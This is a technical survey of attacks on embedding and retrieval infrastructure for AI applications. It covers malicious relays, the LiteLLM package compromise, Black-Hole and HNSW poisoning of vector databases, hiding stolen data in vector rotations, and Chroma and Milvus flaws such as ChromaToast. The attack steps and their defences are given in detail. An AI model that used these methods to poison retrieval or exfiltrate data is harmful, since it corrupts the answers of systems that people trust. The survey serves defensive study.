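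Many applications call model providers through a relay (also called a gateway or router), which may be a library inside the application, a server that the company runs or a third-party service. According to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026), developers use routers to manage access keys, cut costs and switch to another model when one fails.

A relay can usually replace an unavailable chat model with another, but doing this with embedding models is risky because the new vectors are unrelated to the stored ones.

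A relay decrypts the traffic before passing it on, so its operator can alter questions and vectors just as the provider can. The same study of routers cites *Your Agent Is Mine* (2026), which found malicious relays in the wild that could manipulate language models' tool calls or steal secrets.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 commercial relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They asked factual questions that the official model answers correctly and cheaper models tend to miss, and flagged a relay if its accuracy differed noticeably from the official service's. They flagged 7 of the 10 relays that charged less than the official price and 2 of the 10 that charged the same or more. With so few relays, the difference between the price groups could be chance (p = 0.07). When they repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, 7 of 35 combinations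 of relay and model had gained or lost a flag. A flag doesn't prove that the relay used another model, since altered instructions or stored answers could also change accuracy.

Wu and colleagues also found that, for identical requests, five relays reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service. They couldn't tell whether the relays had added text or only inflated the count. A chat model can often answer a question correctly despite extra text in front of it, but an embedding represents everything the model receives. If a relay put the same 4,200 tokens in front of every short question, the questions would probably all get similar vectors and retrieval would visibly fail, but a few added words would be harder to notice.

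Token counts are a weak check on whether a relay has changed the text. OpenAI publishes the tokenizer for its embedding models, so a customer can count the tokens in a passage and compare the result with the number billed. A relay that changes the text and also falsifies the count would pass this check.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes a relay called AEGIS that handles readable text only inside an enclave, a protected part of a computer. Customers can verify the enclave's software before sending anything. In tests, AEGIS blocked all four relay attacks. The same design should protect embeddings from a dishonest relay, but not from a dishonest embedding provider.

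### The LiteLLM incident

Attackers can also compromise relay software run by an honest operator. LiteLLM is an open-source library and gateway that gives applications one interface to more than 100 model services, for embeddings and chat. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public site from which Python developers install libraries. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) suggests they got in through Trivy, a security scanner used in LiteLLM's build process.

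LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 both contained malicious code in the file that runs the gateway. The code collected access keys, cloud credentials and database passwords, and sent them to a server whose address imitated LiteLLM's. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing 1.82.8 was enough to trigger the theft, whereas 1.82.7 did nothing until a program loaded the affected part of the library.

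The two first-hand accounts differ on how long the versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine and reports over 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable, because PyPI runs the site and also gives the time of the first report within that period. LiteLLM itself warns that anyone who installed the library during a window of more than five hours may be affected.

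PyPI estimates from download counts that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations did not specify a version and took the newest one. Companies that used LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because the image specifies exact versions.

Both accounts describe stolen secrets, and neither mentions altered requests or vectors. The attackers had code in the gateway, so they could also have changed vectors, but they probably had little reason to. Stolen keys are valuable whoever the victim is, while an altered vector only helps someone who wants a particular company to get a particular wrong answer.

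Neither these accounts nor the relay studies document an embedding provider altering vectors. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the relay studies tested language models and would not have detected altered vectors.

### Testing for a substituted model

Researchers have developed several tests of whether a service runs the language model it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines a substitution as any case in which the probabilities of the provider's answers differ from the advertised model's for at least one prompt. The auditor sees only the answers to the prompts they send.

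Providers that secretly substitute another model usually do it for money. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a service that charged the official price for GPT-5 while its answers matched the profile of GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open model. A provider can make the substitution harder to detect by replacing only some answers. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write at any setting. When a cheaper model wrote 10% of the answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and it raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 honest services. *AgentProv* (2026) instead compares which tools a model chooses to call, and it distinguished all 630 pairs of models tested.

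These tests don't apply to an embedding service, because it returns neither text nor tool calls. Detecting a different model should be easier, however, because an embedding model gives nearly the same vector each time it receives the same text, and another model's vector would be nothing like it. A customer can save the vectors of 50 test sentences on the first day and request them again every week. If another model now handles a random 10% of requests, the chance that it handles none of the 50 is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

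Checking against saved vectors fails if a relay has used a cheaper model from the start, because the saved vectors then come from that model too. The customer would need reference vectors from the official service.

Targeted tampering is much harder to find. If a service alters a fraction f of all texts and the customer tests n of them at random, the chance of including at least one altered text is

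1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If the service alters the vector for one text in 10,000, testing 50 texts has about a 0.5% chance of including that one. Testing the most important passages improves the odds. But if the service has returned the same altered vector for a passage since the first day, the new vector will match the saved one and the test will pass.

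## Malicious vectors written into the database

An attacker who can write to the vector database can change what it retrieves without altering the embedding model or the service that runs it. The database ranks passages by their vectors and does not check that a vector encodes the text stored beside it. For example, the attacker could store the sentence "The canteen closes at three" with a vector close to those of questions about leave. An employee who asks about leave would then get the canteen's closing time.

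An attacker can get a malicious vector into the database by compromising the ingestion job (the program that loads documents), by stealing write credentials, or by publishing a dataset with ready-made embeddings that the company then loads. Flaws in database software sometimes also give outsiders write access.

Writing a chosen vector into the database is much easier than finding text that embeds to it. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) used HotFlip to search for text whose embedding would match a chosen vector. The best texts were unreadable and had an average cosine similarity of 0.86 with the target, an angle of about 30°. An attacker who writes vectors directly matches the target exactly and can attach any text, including fluent text that passes a perplexity filter.

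A small change to one vector, such as turning passage B by 6°, affects a few questions about one subject. The Black-Hole Attack, which Li and colleagues published in April 2026, is designed to affect most questions without the attacker knowing any of them in advance.

### Why a central vector attracts questions

Suppose a collection holds n vectors x₁ to xₙ, all of length 1, and call their mean c. The average cosine between two of them, picked at random, is

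(1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ·xⱼ = c·c = |c|²

Now take the vector h = c/|c|, which points the same way as the mean but has length 1. Its average cosine with the collection is

(1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ·h = c·h = |c|

The mean c of different unit vectors is shorter than 1, so |c| is larger than |c|². If |c| is 0.6, two random passages have an average cosine of 0.36, but the central vector has an average cosine of 0.6 with the passages.

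A question can therefore be closer to the centre than to the passage that answers it. In this example, three passages have vectors at right angles to one another, and the question is mainly about leave.

| Vector | Coordinates | Cosine with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Question | (0.8, 0.42, 0.42) | 1 |
| Leave rule | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 |
| Parking rule | (0, 1, 0) | 0.42 |
| Canteen hours | (0, 0, 1) | 0.42 |
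| Planted central vector | (0.58, 0.58, 0.58) | 0.95 |

Li and colleagues report that real collections have almost no vectors near the centre, an area they call the black-hole region. A vector planted there has few others nearby to compete with.

One central vector is not enough for a large collection, because the search returns only the vectors nearest the question. If a question's cosines with the stored passages follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.06, a central vector at 0.6 is four standard deviations above the mean. In a collection of 100 passages, the chance that any passage scores higher is only 0.3%. In a collection of a million, about 32 passages score higher, so the central vector misses the top ten. Real collections are even harder for the attacker, because they contain groups of passages on the question's subject.

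Li and colleagues tested collections of 100 to 100,000 passages and found that the overall centre became less likely to be the nearest vector as the collection grew. The attacker gets around this by dividing the collection into small clusters and planting vectors at the centre of each. With clusters of about 100 passages, the cluster's centre was nearest in over 74% of cases by cosine similarity, whatever the size of the collection.

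The effect also needs many dimensions. In simulated data it almost disappeared at 10 dimensions. In three older collections with 96 to 128 dimensions, planted vectors took only 11 to 26% of the top-ten places.

### Planting vectors at thousands of centres

For the main attack, Li and colleagues used k-means to sort the stored vectors into more than 3,000 clusters. This algorithm repeatedly assigns each vector to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its group. Li and colleagues then planted vectors very close to each centre until the planted vectors made up about 1% of the collection.

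According to the paper's summary, planted vectors take about 30% of all top-ten places when they surround the single overall centre, and about 80% when they surround the cluster centres. In the full results, the share reaches 80% only on HotpotQA. The table gives this share averaged over three embedding models.

| Index | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (compares the question with every vector) | 73% | 53% | 38% |
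| HNSW (follows links between neighbours) | 77% | 54% | 40% |
| IVF-Flat (searches only the nearest groups of vectors) | 75% | 54% | 40% |
| IVF-PQ (the same, with compressed vectors) | 69% | 52% | 39% |

The type of index makes little difference, because the attack depends on where the planted vectors are, and every index is designed to find the vectors nearest a query. At least one planted vector appeared in the top ten results for 87 to 95% of HotpotQA questions and 46 to 75% of MS MARCO questions.

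MS MARCO has about nine million passages, so 1% is roughly 90,000 vectors, though Li and colleagues describe this as a small number. Someone would probably notice that many new entries in a database that normally grows by a few hundred a day. When the proportion was reduced from 1% to 0.1%, with Contriever as the embedding model, the share of places fell from 77% to 41% on HotpotQA and from about 54% to 16% on the other two datasets.

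### How much the attacker has to read

An attacker who writes vectors still has to find the centres. Li and colleagues tested four levels of access. The table shows the share of top-ten places that malicious vectors took at the first three levels, again with Contriever.

| What the attacker can read | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All stored vectors | 77% | 53% | 55% |
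| A tenth of the stored vectors | 62% | 26% | 19% |
| No stored vectors, but the attacker knows the embedding model | 93% | 81% | 39% |

The paper's claim that a tenth of the vectors gives more than half the effect of a full export is true of the first two datasets but not of MS MARCO.

The attacker who reads nothing from the database does best on two of the three datasets. This attacker collects questions from public datasets, embeds them with the same model, clusters the embeddings and plants a vector at the centre of each cluster. Questions resemble each other in form, so their embeddings tend to lie apart from those of the passages. Vectors planted among the questions are therefore closer to a user's next question than vectors planted among the passages.

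The method took more than 30% of places on 10 of 14 datasets. It did poorly on the other four, where questions and passages have similar embeddings. In Quora, for example, both are questions, and in ArguAna, both are arguments. The handbook assistant compares short questions with long rules, so it would probably be vulnerable.

The success on public questions might reflect overlap between the attacker's questions and the test questions. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by using a 138-million-passage version of MS MARCO and separately collected questions with no overlap. In this test, planted vectors took 82% of the places.

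The remaining attacker poisons a public dataset and waits for someone to download it. Li and colleagues planted vectors in copies of three Hugging Face datasets that include embeddings: a million DBpedia descriptions, a set of emoji descriptions and a set of Wikipedia articles. The planted vectors made up 71 to 76% of the top-ten results. A company that uses such a dataset has to embed its questions with the same model the publisher used, so the attacker knows the model without guessing.

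A company that adds its own documents to the download could weaken the attack. When the researchers enlarged the original collection by half with passages from other datasets, the planted vectors' share fell from 77% to 33% on HotpotQA but barely changed on MS MARCO. As with altered models, the attacker also has to persuade people to download a modified copy, which the experiment did not test.

### What happens to the answers

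Li and colleagues also attacked LongRAG, a complete question-answering system. Its F1 score (word overlap with the correct answer) fell from 52 to 37 on HotpotQA and from 23 to 8 on MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several facts. The loss on HotpotQA is smaller than expected from the retrieval results, perhaps because the language model ignored some irrelevant passages or could answer without the retrieved text.

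A reranker should lower the rank of a planted passage if its text is unrelated to the question. At least one planted passage still remained in the results for more than 80% of questions, even when the reranker had the most candidates to choose from. This measure counts any planted passage in the results, so it doesn't show whether the reranker moved planted passages down.

The attack also has limited precision. A vector retrieved for questions about leave, parking and the canteen can carry only one text, which cannot give a specific false answer to all of them. The text could contain an advertisement, a phishing link or instructions to the language model, or it could just displace the relevant passages from the search results. An attacker who wants the system to give the wrong number of days of leave would do better to alter one or two vectors on that subject.

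### Removing planted vectors

The attack exploits hubness, so one defence is to recompute all the vectors to reduce it, and another is to find and delete the hubs. Li and colleagues tested three ways of recomputing the vectors and one way of deleting hubs. The first three columns of figures show the share of top-ten results that were still planted vectors, and the last shows how many of the correct results the search still found.

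| Defence | HotpotQA | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | Correct results found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 53% | 55% | |
| Z-score normalisation | 83% | 69% | 65% | 86–90% |
| Subtract the mean, then restore length 1 | 2% | 10% | 12% | 59–77% |
| noHub, which rearranges the vectors | 1% | 47% | 14% | 5–11% |
| Delete vectors that are retrieved too often | 7% | 2% | 2% | 95–96% |

Subtracting the mean counters the attack because it removes the component that makes the centre close to everything. But that component also carries some of the meaning, so the search loses a quarter or more of its correct results. Z-score normalisation made the attack slightly stronger.

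Deletion looks much better. The company searches for the neighbours of each vector in a small sample of its database and counts how often every stored vector turns up. It then deletes any vector whose count is more than twice the median, leaving zero counts out of the median. With an approximate index, the searches take 1 to 17 seconds.

However, deletion largely fails against an attacker who plants vectors among the questions, because the sample consists of passages and the planted vectors are not near passages. The planted share fell only from 93% to 92% on HotpotQA and from 81% to 68% on Natural Questions. SeCon-RAG, a filter that removes vectors close to cluster centres, has the same weakness. It caught 98% of the vectors planted among passages but only 14% of those planted among questions. Sampling real questions from the application's logs might help, but Li and colleagues did not try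 this.

Embedding every document again also removes the planted vectors. Li and colleagues suggest doing this with a new model, but the same model should work too, since the planted vectors were not computed from the texts stored with them. They consider it too expensive for regular use, although they estimate that 138 million passages would cost $166 with OpenAI's smaller embedding model and $1,079 with the larger one. A company with a small collection, such as a staff handbook, could do it every night. The harmful texts would remain in the collection, but the search would return them only when their wording matched a question.

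### Checking vectors before they enter the index

Companies can also scan for hubs. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, 2026) presents an open-source scanner from Cisco that works with FAISS, Pinecone, Qdrant and Weaviate. The scanner looks for vectors that are retrieved unusually often and for vectors that turn up in searches on unrelated subjects. It also tests whether the search keeps returning a vector when the questions change slightly. A scan finds a hub only after it has entered the index, so the hub can affect answers until the next scan.

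In June 2026, Pathak and Sharma proposed checking each document before the search can return it. Their filter keeps a list of M test questions and, for each one, the similarity of its k-th nearest passage, τ. A new document d would enter the top k for question q if its similarity to q is higher than that question's τ. The document's score is

h(d) = (number of test questions whose top k it would enter) / M

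The filter quarantines a document for human review if its score exceeds a threshold. The main test used 5,571 questions (M) and retrieved the top ten documents (k) for each from a collection of 100,000. The average document therefore appeared in the top ten for about half a question, compared with a threshold of about four questions.

| Documents | Quarantined |
|---|---|
| Hubs made by choosing the vector freely | 100% in the main setting |
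| Hubs made of text | 91% on average over five runs, 79% in the worst |
| Definitions and overviews | 1.1% |
| Random ordinary documents | 1.2% |
| Natural hubs (the 1% of documents that questions retrieve most) | 86% |

The filter adds only about 3% to the time needed to load a document. Its false alarms are a bigger problem than one would expect from their 1.2% rate, because most of them are natural hubs, the documents that people use most. These hubs make up 1% of the collection, and the filter stops 86% of them. Pathak and Sharma suggest checking where the hubs came from, because their vectors look the same as an attacker's.

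The filter also misses some hubs. With the embedding model e5-large-v2, it caught only 58% of hubs aimed at a single topic. In a set of documents about COVID-19, with just 50 questions, a hub could dominate searches on its own topic without appearing in enough others to be flagged. A second version of the filter, with a separate threshold for each topic, did no better.

The filter runs in the ingestion path, so an attacker with stolen write credentials can bypass it by adding vectors directly to the database. A periodic scan would still cover those vectors, and Pathak and Sharma recommend keeping one as a backup.

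An attacker can also split an attack across several documents. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) concludes that this kind of filter stops broad hubs but not a group of documents that each pass it and together poison one question. If the application fetches five passages, an attacker could plant five vectors next to the question about carrying over leave. Each might enter the top ten for only two or three test questions, but together they would fill the results for the leave question. Turning passage B by 6° is even harder for the filter to catch, because B appears in the results for only a few more questions and no document is added to the collection.

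The Black-Hole Attack falls somewhere in between. A vector at one of 3,000 cluster centres attracts only the questions near that cluster, so it would score far lower than a vector at the overall centre. Pathak and Sharma did not test their filter on this attack.

### Graph search and planted texts

Many large applications use an HNSW index, which changes what an attacker has to do. The index arranges the stored vectors in layers. The upper layers contain few vectors, joined by long links, and the bottom layer contains every vector, linked to its near neighbours. A search starts at a fixed vector in the top layer, moves to whichever neighbour is closest to the question's vector, and drops down a layer when it can get no closer. In the bottom layer, it keeps a list of the closest vectors found so far, explores their neighbours, and stops when the list no longer improves. The ef_search setting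 controls the length of the list.

An HNSW search is faster than an exact search because it compares the question only with the vectors it reaches. *Poisoning the Neighborhood* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) measured 0.7 milliseconds per question with 500,000 documents, compared with 70.5 for an exact search. However, the search can miss a planted passage that is among the closest to the question if no path leads to it. With a million documents, the share of questions for which Topic-FlipRAG, an earlier text-poisoning attack, got a planted text into the results was 17 percentage points lower with HNSW than with exact search.

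Chen and colleagues designed their own attack for this kind of search, using planted texts rather than vectors. The attacker puts 40 or 60 documents on websites that the application may index, without knowing the embedding model or the users' questions. The attacker wants the application to recommend something they have chosen, such as a product, whenever people ask for advice on one topic.

A language model writes 1,500 questions on the topic, and the attacker groups them by similarity. Most of the planted documents, called satellites, each answer one small group of questions. The other two to four, called hubs, cover the whole topic. (Here "hub" does not mean a vector close to everything in the collection.) All the documents make the same claim about the same product, so their embeddings are similar and the index tends to link them. A search that reaches one of them is likely to follow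 links to others.

Chen and colleagues tested the attack on eight topics with 5,000 new questions for each. These are the results with 40 planted documents, Wikipedia as the collection and Llama 3.1 8B as the language model:

| Documents in the collection | Questions that retrieved a planted text | Answers that made the attacker's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 89% | 41% |
| 1 million | 78% | 33% |
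| 2 million | 72% | 29% |

When Topic-FlipRAG was adapted to the same goal, the system retrieved a planted text for under 2% of questions in the largest collection. The new attack needs far fewer entries than the Black-Hole Attack, only 40 documents in a collection of two million (0.002%), but it covers one topic instead of every subject in the collection. Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and Qwen3 30B, the other model tested, made the recommendation slightly less often.

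The graph structure accounts for less of this success than the paper's emphasis suggests. When Chen and colleagues removed the hubs and used only satellites, the attack still reached 56% of questions with the shortest candidate list tested (ef_search of 16), compared with 66% for the full design. With a list of 256 (the main experiments used 128), the hubs' advantage from the graph fell to about one percentage point. Most of the success therefore seems to come from covering the topic thoroughly, and the links help mainly when a company sets its search to run very fast.

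Hubness checks caught none of the planted documents at thresholds that flagged just under 1% of ordinary ones. This fits the weakness Pathak and Sharma found with specialised topics, because each planted document is retrieved often only for its own small group of questions. A perplexity filter strict enough to remove half the planted documents also removed a quarter of the ordinary ones. Reranking lowered the attack's success rate by three to five percentage points.

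A text filter might catch such an attack in some other way, because the evidence is in the documents. Vectors planted by the Black-Hole Attack leave no such evidence. HNSW did not hinder them either, since they took slightly more places in the search results with HNSW than with exact search in the earlier table. A central vector is close to many others, so the HNSW index probably gives it many links.

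In both attacks, the database still builds its own graph. An attacker who can edit the index files might instead delete the links to a passage, so that searches never find it even though its text and vector are unchanged. Nobody appears to have published a test of this.

### Hiding data inside vectors

People with write access can also use vectors to carry stolen information. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) describes an engineer who can load documents into the database and read its backups. The engineer's employer scans outgoing files for confidential text. The engineer hides the text in small changes to the vectors of harmless documents and takes out a backup, and the scans miss the text because it is encoded as numbers.

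One method adds random-looking noise whose pattern encodes the data. Another uses rotation. The sender divides the vector's d numbers into pairs, treats each pair as a point on a plane and turns it by one of 2ᵇ possible angles, which stores b bits. The receiver compares the turned vector with the original and reads off the angles. The most that one vector can hold is

⌊d/2⌋ × b bits

At 10 bits per pair of dimensions, an attacker can store at most 15,360 bits, or 1,920 bytes, in a 3,072-dimensional vector from OpenAI's larger embedding model. Storing that much rotates the vector until its cosine similarity with the original is about 0, so the search would no longer find the document. Wanger estimates that an attacker can store about 290 bytes while keeping the similarity above 0.7, but the limit is probably higher, because storing 512 bytes left a similarity of roughly 0.7 in the paper's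 measurements.

The receiver needs the original vectors, so the method works only with documents that the attacker wrote or already has. It is also slow, since a one-megabyte file would take more than 15,000 passages at 64 bytes per vector.

Wanger trained two standard anomaly detectors on clean vectors and tested whether they could pick out altered ones. The table shows the better detector's AUC, the chance that it rates an altered vector as more suspicious than a clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

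| Change | Cosine with the original | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, weakest setting | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Noise, twice as strong | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Noise, ten times as strong | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Rotation by small angles | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Rotation that stores 64 bytes | 0.97–0.98 | 0.58–0.61 |
| Rotation that stores 256 bytes | 0.84–0.87 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Rotation that stores 512 bytes | 0.70–0.72 | 1.00 |

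Even weak noise pushes vectors out of the region where clean ones lie. Rotating vectors by small angles preserves their lengths and, if every vector gets the same rotation, the angles between them. The detectors could not distinguish the rotated vectors from clean ones with any of five embedding models, or in a collection of 16,763 medical passages. But Wanger did not show that an undetectable rotation can carry much data. Once a rotation stored a few hundred bytes, it was as easy to detect as noise.

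These detectors were trained on only 27 vectors. In a second test with 6,705 training vectors, the better detector scored 0.83 to 0.92 on 64-byte rotations, and Wanger attributes the improvement to the larger training set. But the second test also used a model with 768 dimensions, where a 64-byte rotation moves a vector much further. Both the cosines (0.87 to 0.90) and the detection scores were close to those for the 256-byte rotations in the table, so the extra training data may have made little difference.

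Ordinary use of the application would not reveal a small rotation. With rephrased questions, the right document came first 82.8% of the time both before and after the rotation. With noise at the middle strength, it came first 80.4% of the time. Some forms of compression damage the hidden data. Product quantisation, which replaces parts of a vector with entries from a small table, distorted every vector more than most of the hiding methods did.

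The detectors also failed against an attacker who knew how they worked. In one test, a detector always caught random noise of a given size but missed a change within the same limit that was designed to evade it. The altered vectors kept a cosine of 0.999 with the originals and looked more normal than the clean ones. Wanger did not check whether such a change could also carry data, but an attacker who only wants to alter a ranking doesn't need it to. The 6° turn of passage B, with a cosine of 0.9945, is a smaller change than the weakest noise in the table, so a detector of this kind would probably miss it. Wanger treats statistical detection as only a first filter and proposes that companies sign each vector when the model produces it, using a scheme called VectorPin.

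## Security flaws in vector database software

An attacker who wants to plant or alter vectors needs access to the database, and ordinary software flaws can provide it. Some let in anyone who can reach the server over a network. Others let a user with limited privileges on a shared server read and change other people's data. Since late 2025, researchers have disclosed such flaws in Chroma, in Milvus (another open-source vector database) and in software that connects applications to pgvector, an extension that lets the general-purpose database PostgreSQL store and search vectors.

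### How ChromaToast works

Chroma has two servers, one written in Rust and one in Python. ChromaToast (CVE-2026-45829) is a flaw in the Python server.

Chroma keeps passages and their vectors in groups called collections. A program that asks the server to create a collection can also name the embedding model to use, because some models suit technical documents and others suit short questions or several languages. Tonglet (2026), in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, explains that the Python server acts on this choice too early. When a stranger without a password sends such a request, the server takes these steps:

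1. It reads the settings in the request, including the name of the model.
2. It downloads the model from Hugging Face and loads it. If the settings allow this, it also runs Python code that came with the model.
3. It checks who sent the request.
4. It rejects the request.

The rejection comes only after the attacker's code has run in step 2. The attacker only has to publish a model containing the code beforehand. To an outside observer, the attack looks like a failed request.

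In *CVE-2026-45829*, Lammerts (2026) repeated the attack for the security company Hadrian on a server that required a password. The server refused an ordinary request without the password but ran harmless test code when a similar request named a doctored model. Lammerts loaded the model from the same machine, so this test confirms the order of the steps but not the download. Tonglet demonstrated the attack with a model on Hugging Face.

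### Code that comes with a model

Loading a model usually means reading its weights into a network design that the software already includes. Some models use their own design, so their publishers supply Python files that define it. Hugging Face's library runs those files only if the program loading the model sets the trust_remote_code option to true.

The option is meant for a developer who has decided to trust a publisher, but in Chroma's Python server, the sender of a request could set it. The server checked only that each extra setting in the request was a simple type of value, such as text, a number or true/false. It therefore accepted "true", and three of Chroma's embedding options passed that value to the library that loads the model.

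Model code is more dangerous than an altered tokenizer or altered weights, which can only change what the model computes. Code can do anything the program loading it is allowed to do, such as reading files or opening network connections.

A company can face the same risk without using Chroma. If its developers turn the option on for an embedding model that needs it, and the loader downloads the repository's current version, whoever controls the repository can change the code after the developers have read it.

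### How many servers are vulnerable

ChromaToast affects Chroma's Python server from version 1.0.0 onwards. It does not affect the Rust server. The command "chroma run" starts the Rust server, and Chroma's Docker Hub images have used it since 1.0.0.

Tonglet searched for Chroma servers on Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and found that 73% of them ran version 1.0.0 or later. SecurityWeek's *Unpatched ChromaDB Vulnerability Can Lead to Server Takeover* describes these 73% as affected, but many of them could be running the Rust server program, which is safe. The figure covers both server programs, and the official images have used the Rust one since version 1.0.0.

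The attack also works only if the server has the libraries that load these models. Lammerts writes that most companies running their own Chroma server have them installed, but gives no figures. The server must also be able to fetch the attacker's model, so blocking its connections to Hugging Face stops the easiest form of the attack.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-41683* reports that FOFA, a search engine similar to Shodan, found more than 4,500 Chroma servers. If 73% of those ran version 1.0.0 or later, that would be about 3,300 servers, but an attacker might be able to take over far fewer. These searches also miss servers inside company networks, which an intruder or a dishonest employee can still reach.

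Download counts are an even weaker guide. pepy.tech's *chromadb* recorded about 8.8 million downloads of the Python package in 30 days, but that total includes automated builds, and many programs use Chroma as a library without running a server that accepts outside requests.

Positive Technologies also claims that attackers are already exploiting ChromaToast, but the other accounts of the flaw don't support this. Tonglet reports no attacks, and Lammerts noted on 19 May 2026 that the flaw was not in KEV, the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Both wrote within days of the disclosure, so they could not have known about later attacks. Exploitation is plausible, because Lammerts published working test code the day after Tonglet's article.

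### Disclosure without a fix

HiddenLayer, where Tonglet works, says it first reported the flaw to Chroma on 17 February 2026, using the method on Chroma's security page. It tried other email addresses at the company on 24 February, an industry threat-sharing group on 5 March, and all the earlier channels plus social media on 16 April. It published on 18 May, 90 days after the first report, without a reply from Chroma.

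SecurityWeek adds that an independent researcher known as Azraelxuemo reported the flaw in November 2025 and received no response either. Lammerts instead writes that HiddenLayer reported it in November and Chroma acknowledged the report in December, which conflicts with HiddenLayer's own dates. Lammerts may have confused HiddenLayer's report with Azraelxuemo's, though this wouldn't explain the acknowledgement. In all these accounts, Chroma had at least three months to respond before the details became public.

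Chroma had not released a fix by the end of June 2026. Lammerts tested version 1.5.9, released on 5 May, and found it vulnerable. GitLab's *CVE-2026-45829* (2026) lists versions 1.0.0 to 1.5.9 as affected and gives no solution. OSV, a database of flaws in open-source software, showed "No fix available" beside an entry dated 29 June. The affected range ends at 1.5.9 because that was the newest release at the time, so later versions may also be vulnerable. Companies running the Python server should assume that it is vulnerable unless Chroma states that a later release fixes the flaw.

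Until then, the simplest remedy is to switch to the Rust server. A company that has to keep the Python server can restrict access to trusted machines, or put another program in front of the server that checks passwords before passing requests on. Turning on Chroma's own password check doesn't help, because the server runs it too late.

Tonglet suggests that Chroma move the identity check to the start and remove the extra settings from requests. The first change alone would block unauthenticated users, but a user with a valid login could still name a malicious model.

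### Related flaws in Chroma

HiddenLayer has reported further flaws that an attacker must log in to exploit. Several involve tenants, the customers or departments that share a server but are supposed to see only their own data.

| Flaw | Versions | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-45829 (ChromaToast) | 1.0.0 onwards | Network access to the Python server | Runs code on the server |
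| CVE-2026-45833 | 0.4.17 onwards | A login that may update collections | Runs code on the server |
| CVE-2026-45832 | 0.5.0 onwards | A login and the identifier of another tenant's collection | Reads or changes that collection |
| CVE-2026-45831 | 0.5.0 onwards | A login with read or write permission | The same permission for every tenant's data |

OSV's *CVE-2026-45833* (2026) describes much the same attack as ChromaToast, except that the attacker changes an existing collection instead of creating one. The flaw dates back to version 0.4.17, so it affects some servers outside Tonglet's 73% that ChromaToast doesn't. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3814* (2026), a September record of the same flaw, still describes it as present in "0.4.17 or later".

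Lammerts describes another variant that attacks the programs using the database. Chroma saves a collection's embedding settings with the collection, and client programs use those settings when they embed text. An attacker with a login can save the name of a malicious model in those settings. The next program that embeds text for that collection then runs the attacker's code on its own machine. In the handbook assistant, this could be the program that answers employees' questions. Moving the server's identity check would not prevent this attack.

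The first of the two mistakes behind the tenant flaws is in Chroma's only built-in system for giving users different permissions. According to HiddenLayer's *RBAC Authorization Bypass* (2026), this system checks whether a user may read or write, but never checks whose data the request concerns. Chroma's developers acknowledge in a code comment that the system doesn't support permissions for particular resources. But all the examples in Chroma's official documentation use it, so an administrator who assigned a user to one tenant could easily believe that the user was confined to that tenant.

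The second flaw is in V1, an older set of API endpoints that administrators cannot turn off. HiddenLayer's *V1 API Tenant Isolation Bypass via Null Tenant/Database Context* (2026) shows that V1 sends the permission check an empty value instead of the tenant's name. The server then finds the collection by its identifier alone. A better permission system would not prevent the bypass, because V1 would still give it no tenant name to compare.

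Red Hat's *CVE-2026-45832* stresses that the V1 flaw requires a login and does not let an attacker run code. This is consistent with HiddenLayer's rating, which also assumes a low-level account. Red Hat's AI products include a vulnerable version of Chroma, but they don't run the Python server by default. One of them stores its vectors in Milvus or pgvector instead, and another uses Chroma only as a library. Red Hat points out that a security scanner can report the vulnerable package on a machine where nobody can exploit it.

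If an attack requires a login, a company that trusts its staff and has its own server is protected. The login requirement helps much less when a software firm runs assistants for fifty client companies on one Chroma server, because a user with write access at one client could plant vectors in another client's collection.

Customers of Chroma's hosted service don't run the Python server, but a similar mistake could affect them. HiddenLayer (2026) found that a database query in the system behind Chroma Cloud looked up a collection by its identifier without checking which tenant owned it. Chroma can fix its hosted service without releasing a new version, so the lack of a public fix for the Python server doesn't indicate whether Chroma has fixed the hosted one.

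### Two ways around Milvus's password check

The published flaws in Milvus let an outsider use the database as an administrator, without running any foreign code.

*CVE-2025-64513* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes a flaw in Milvus's proxy, which receives requests and passes them to the rest of the system. An attacker could bypass all of the proxy's identity checks, then read, change or delete any data. Companies that couldn't upgrade immediately could protect themselves by removing one header, a labelled line of extra information, from every incoming request. That workaround suggests the proxy accepted the header as evidence that a request came from a trusted source.

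The second flaw involves Milvus's use of port 9091, one of the numbered channels through which a server accepts connections. Milvus opens this port by default for monitoring and management. According to the US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-26190 Detail*, Milvus also accepted its full set of data commands there, including those for managing credentials, without requiring a password. A debugging function on the same port let callers run expressions of their choice. It required a token, but the default token was easy to predict.

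| | CVE-2025-64513 | CVE-2026-26190 |
|---|---|---|
| Made public | November 2025 | February 2026 |
| Where the attacker connects | The proxy | Port 9091 |
| Fixed in the 2.4 series | 2.4.24 | No fixed version listed |
| Fixed in the 2.5 series | 2.5.21 | 2.5.27 |
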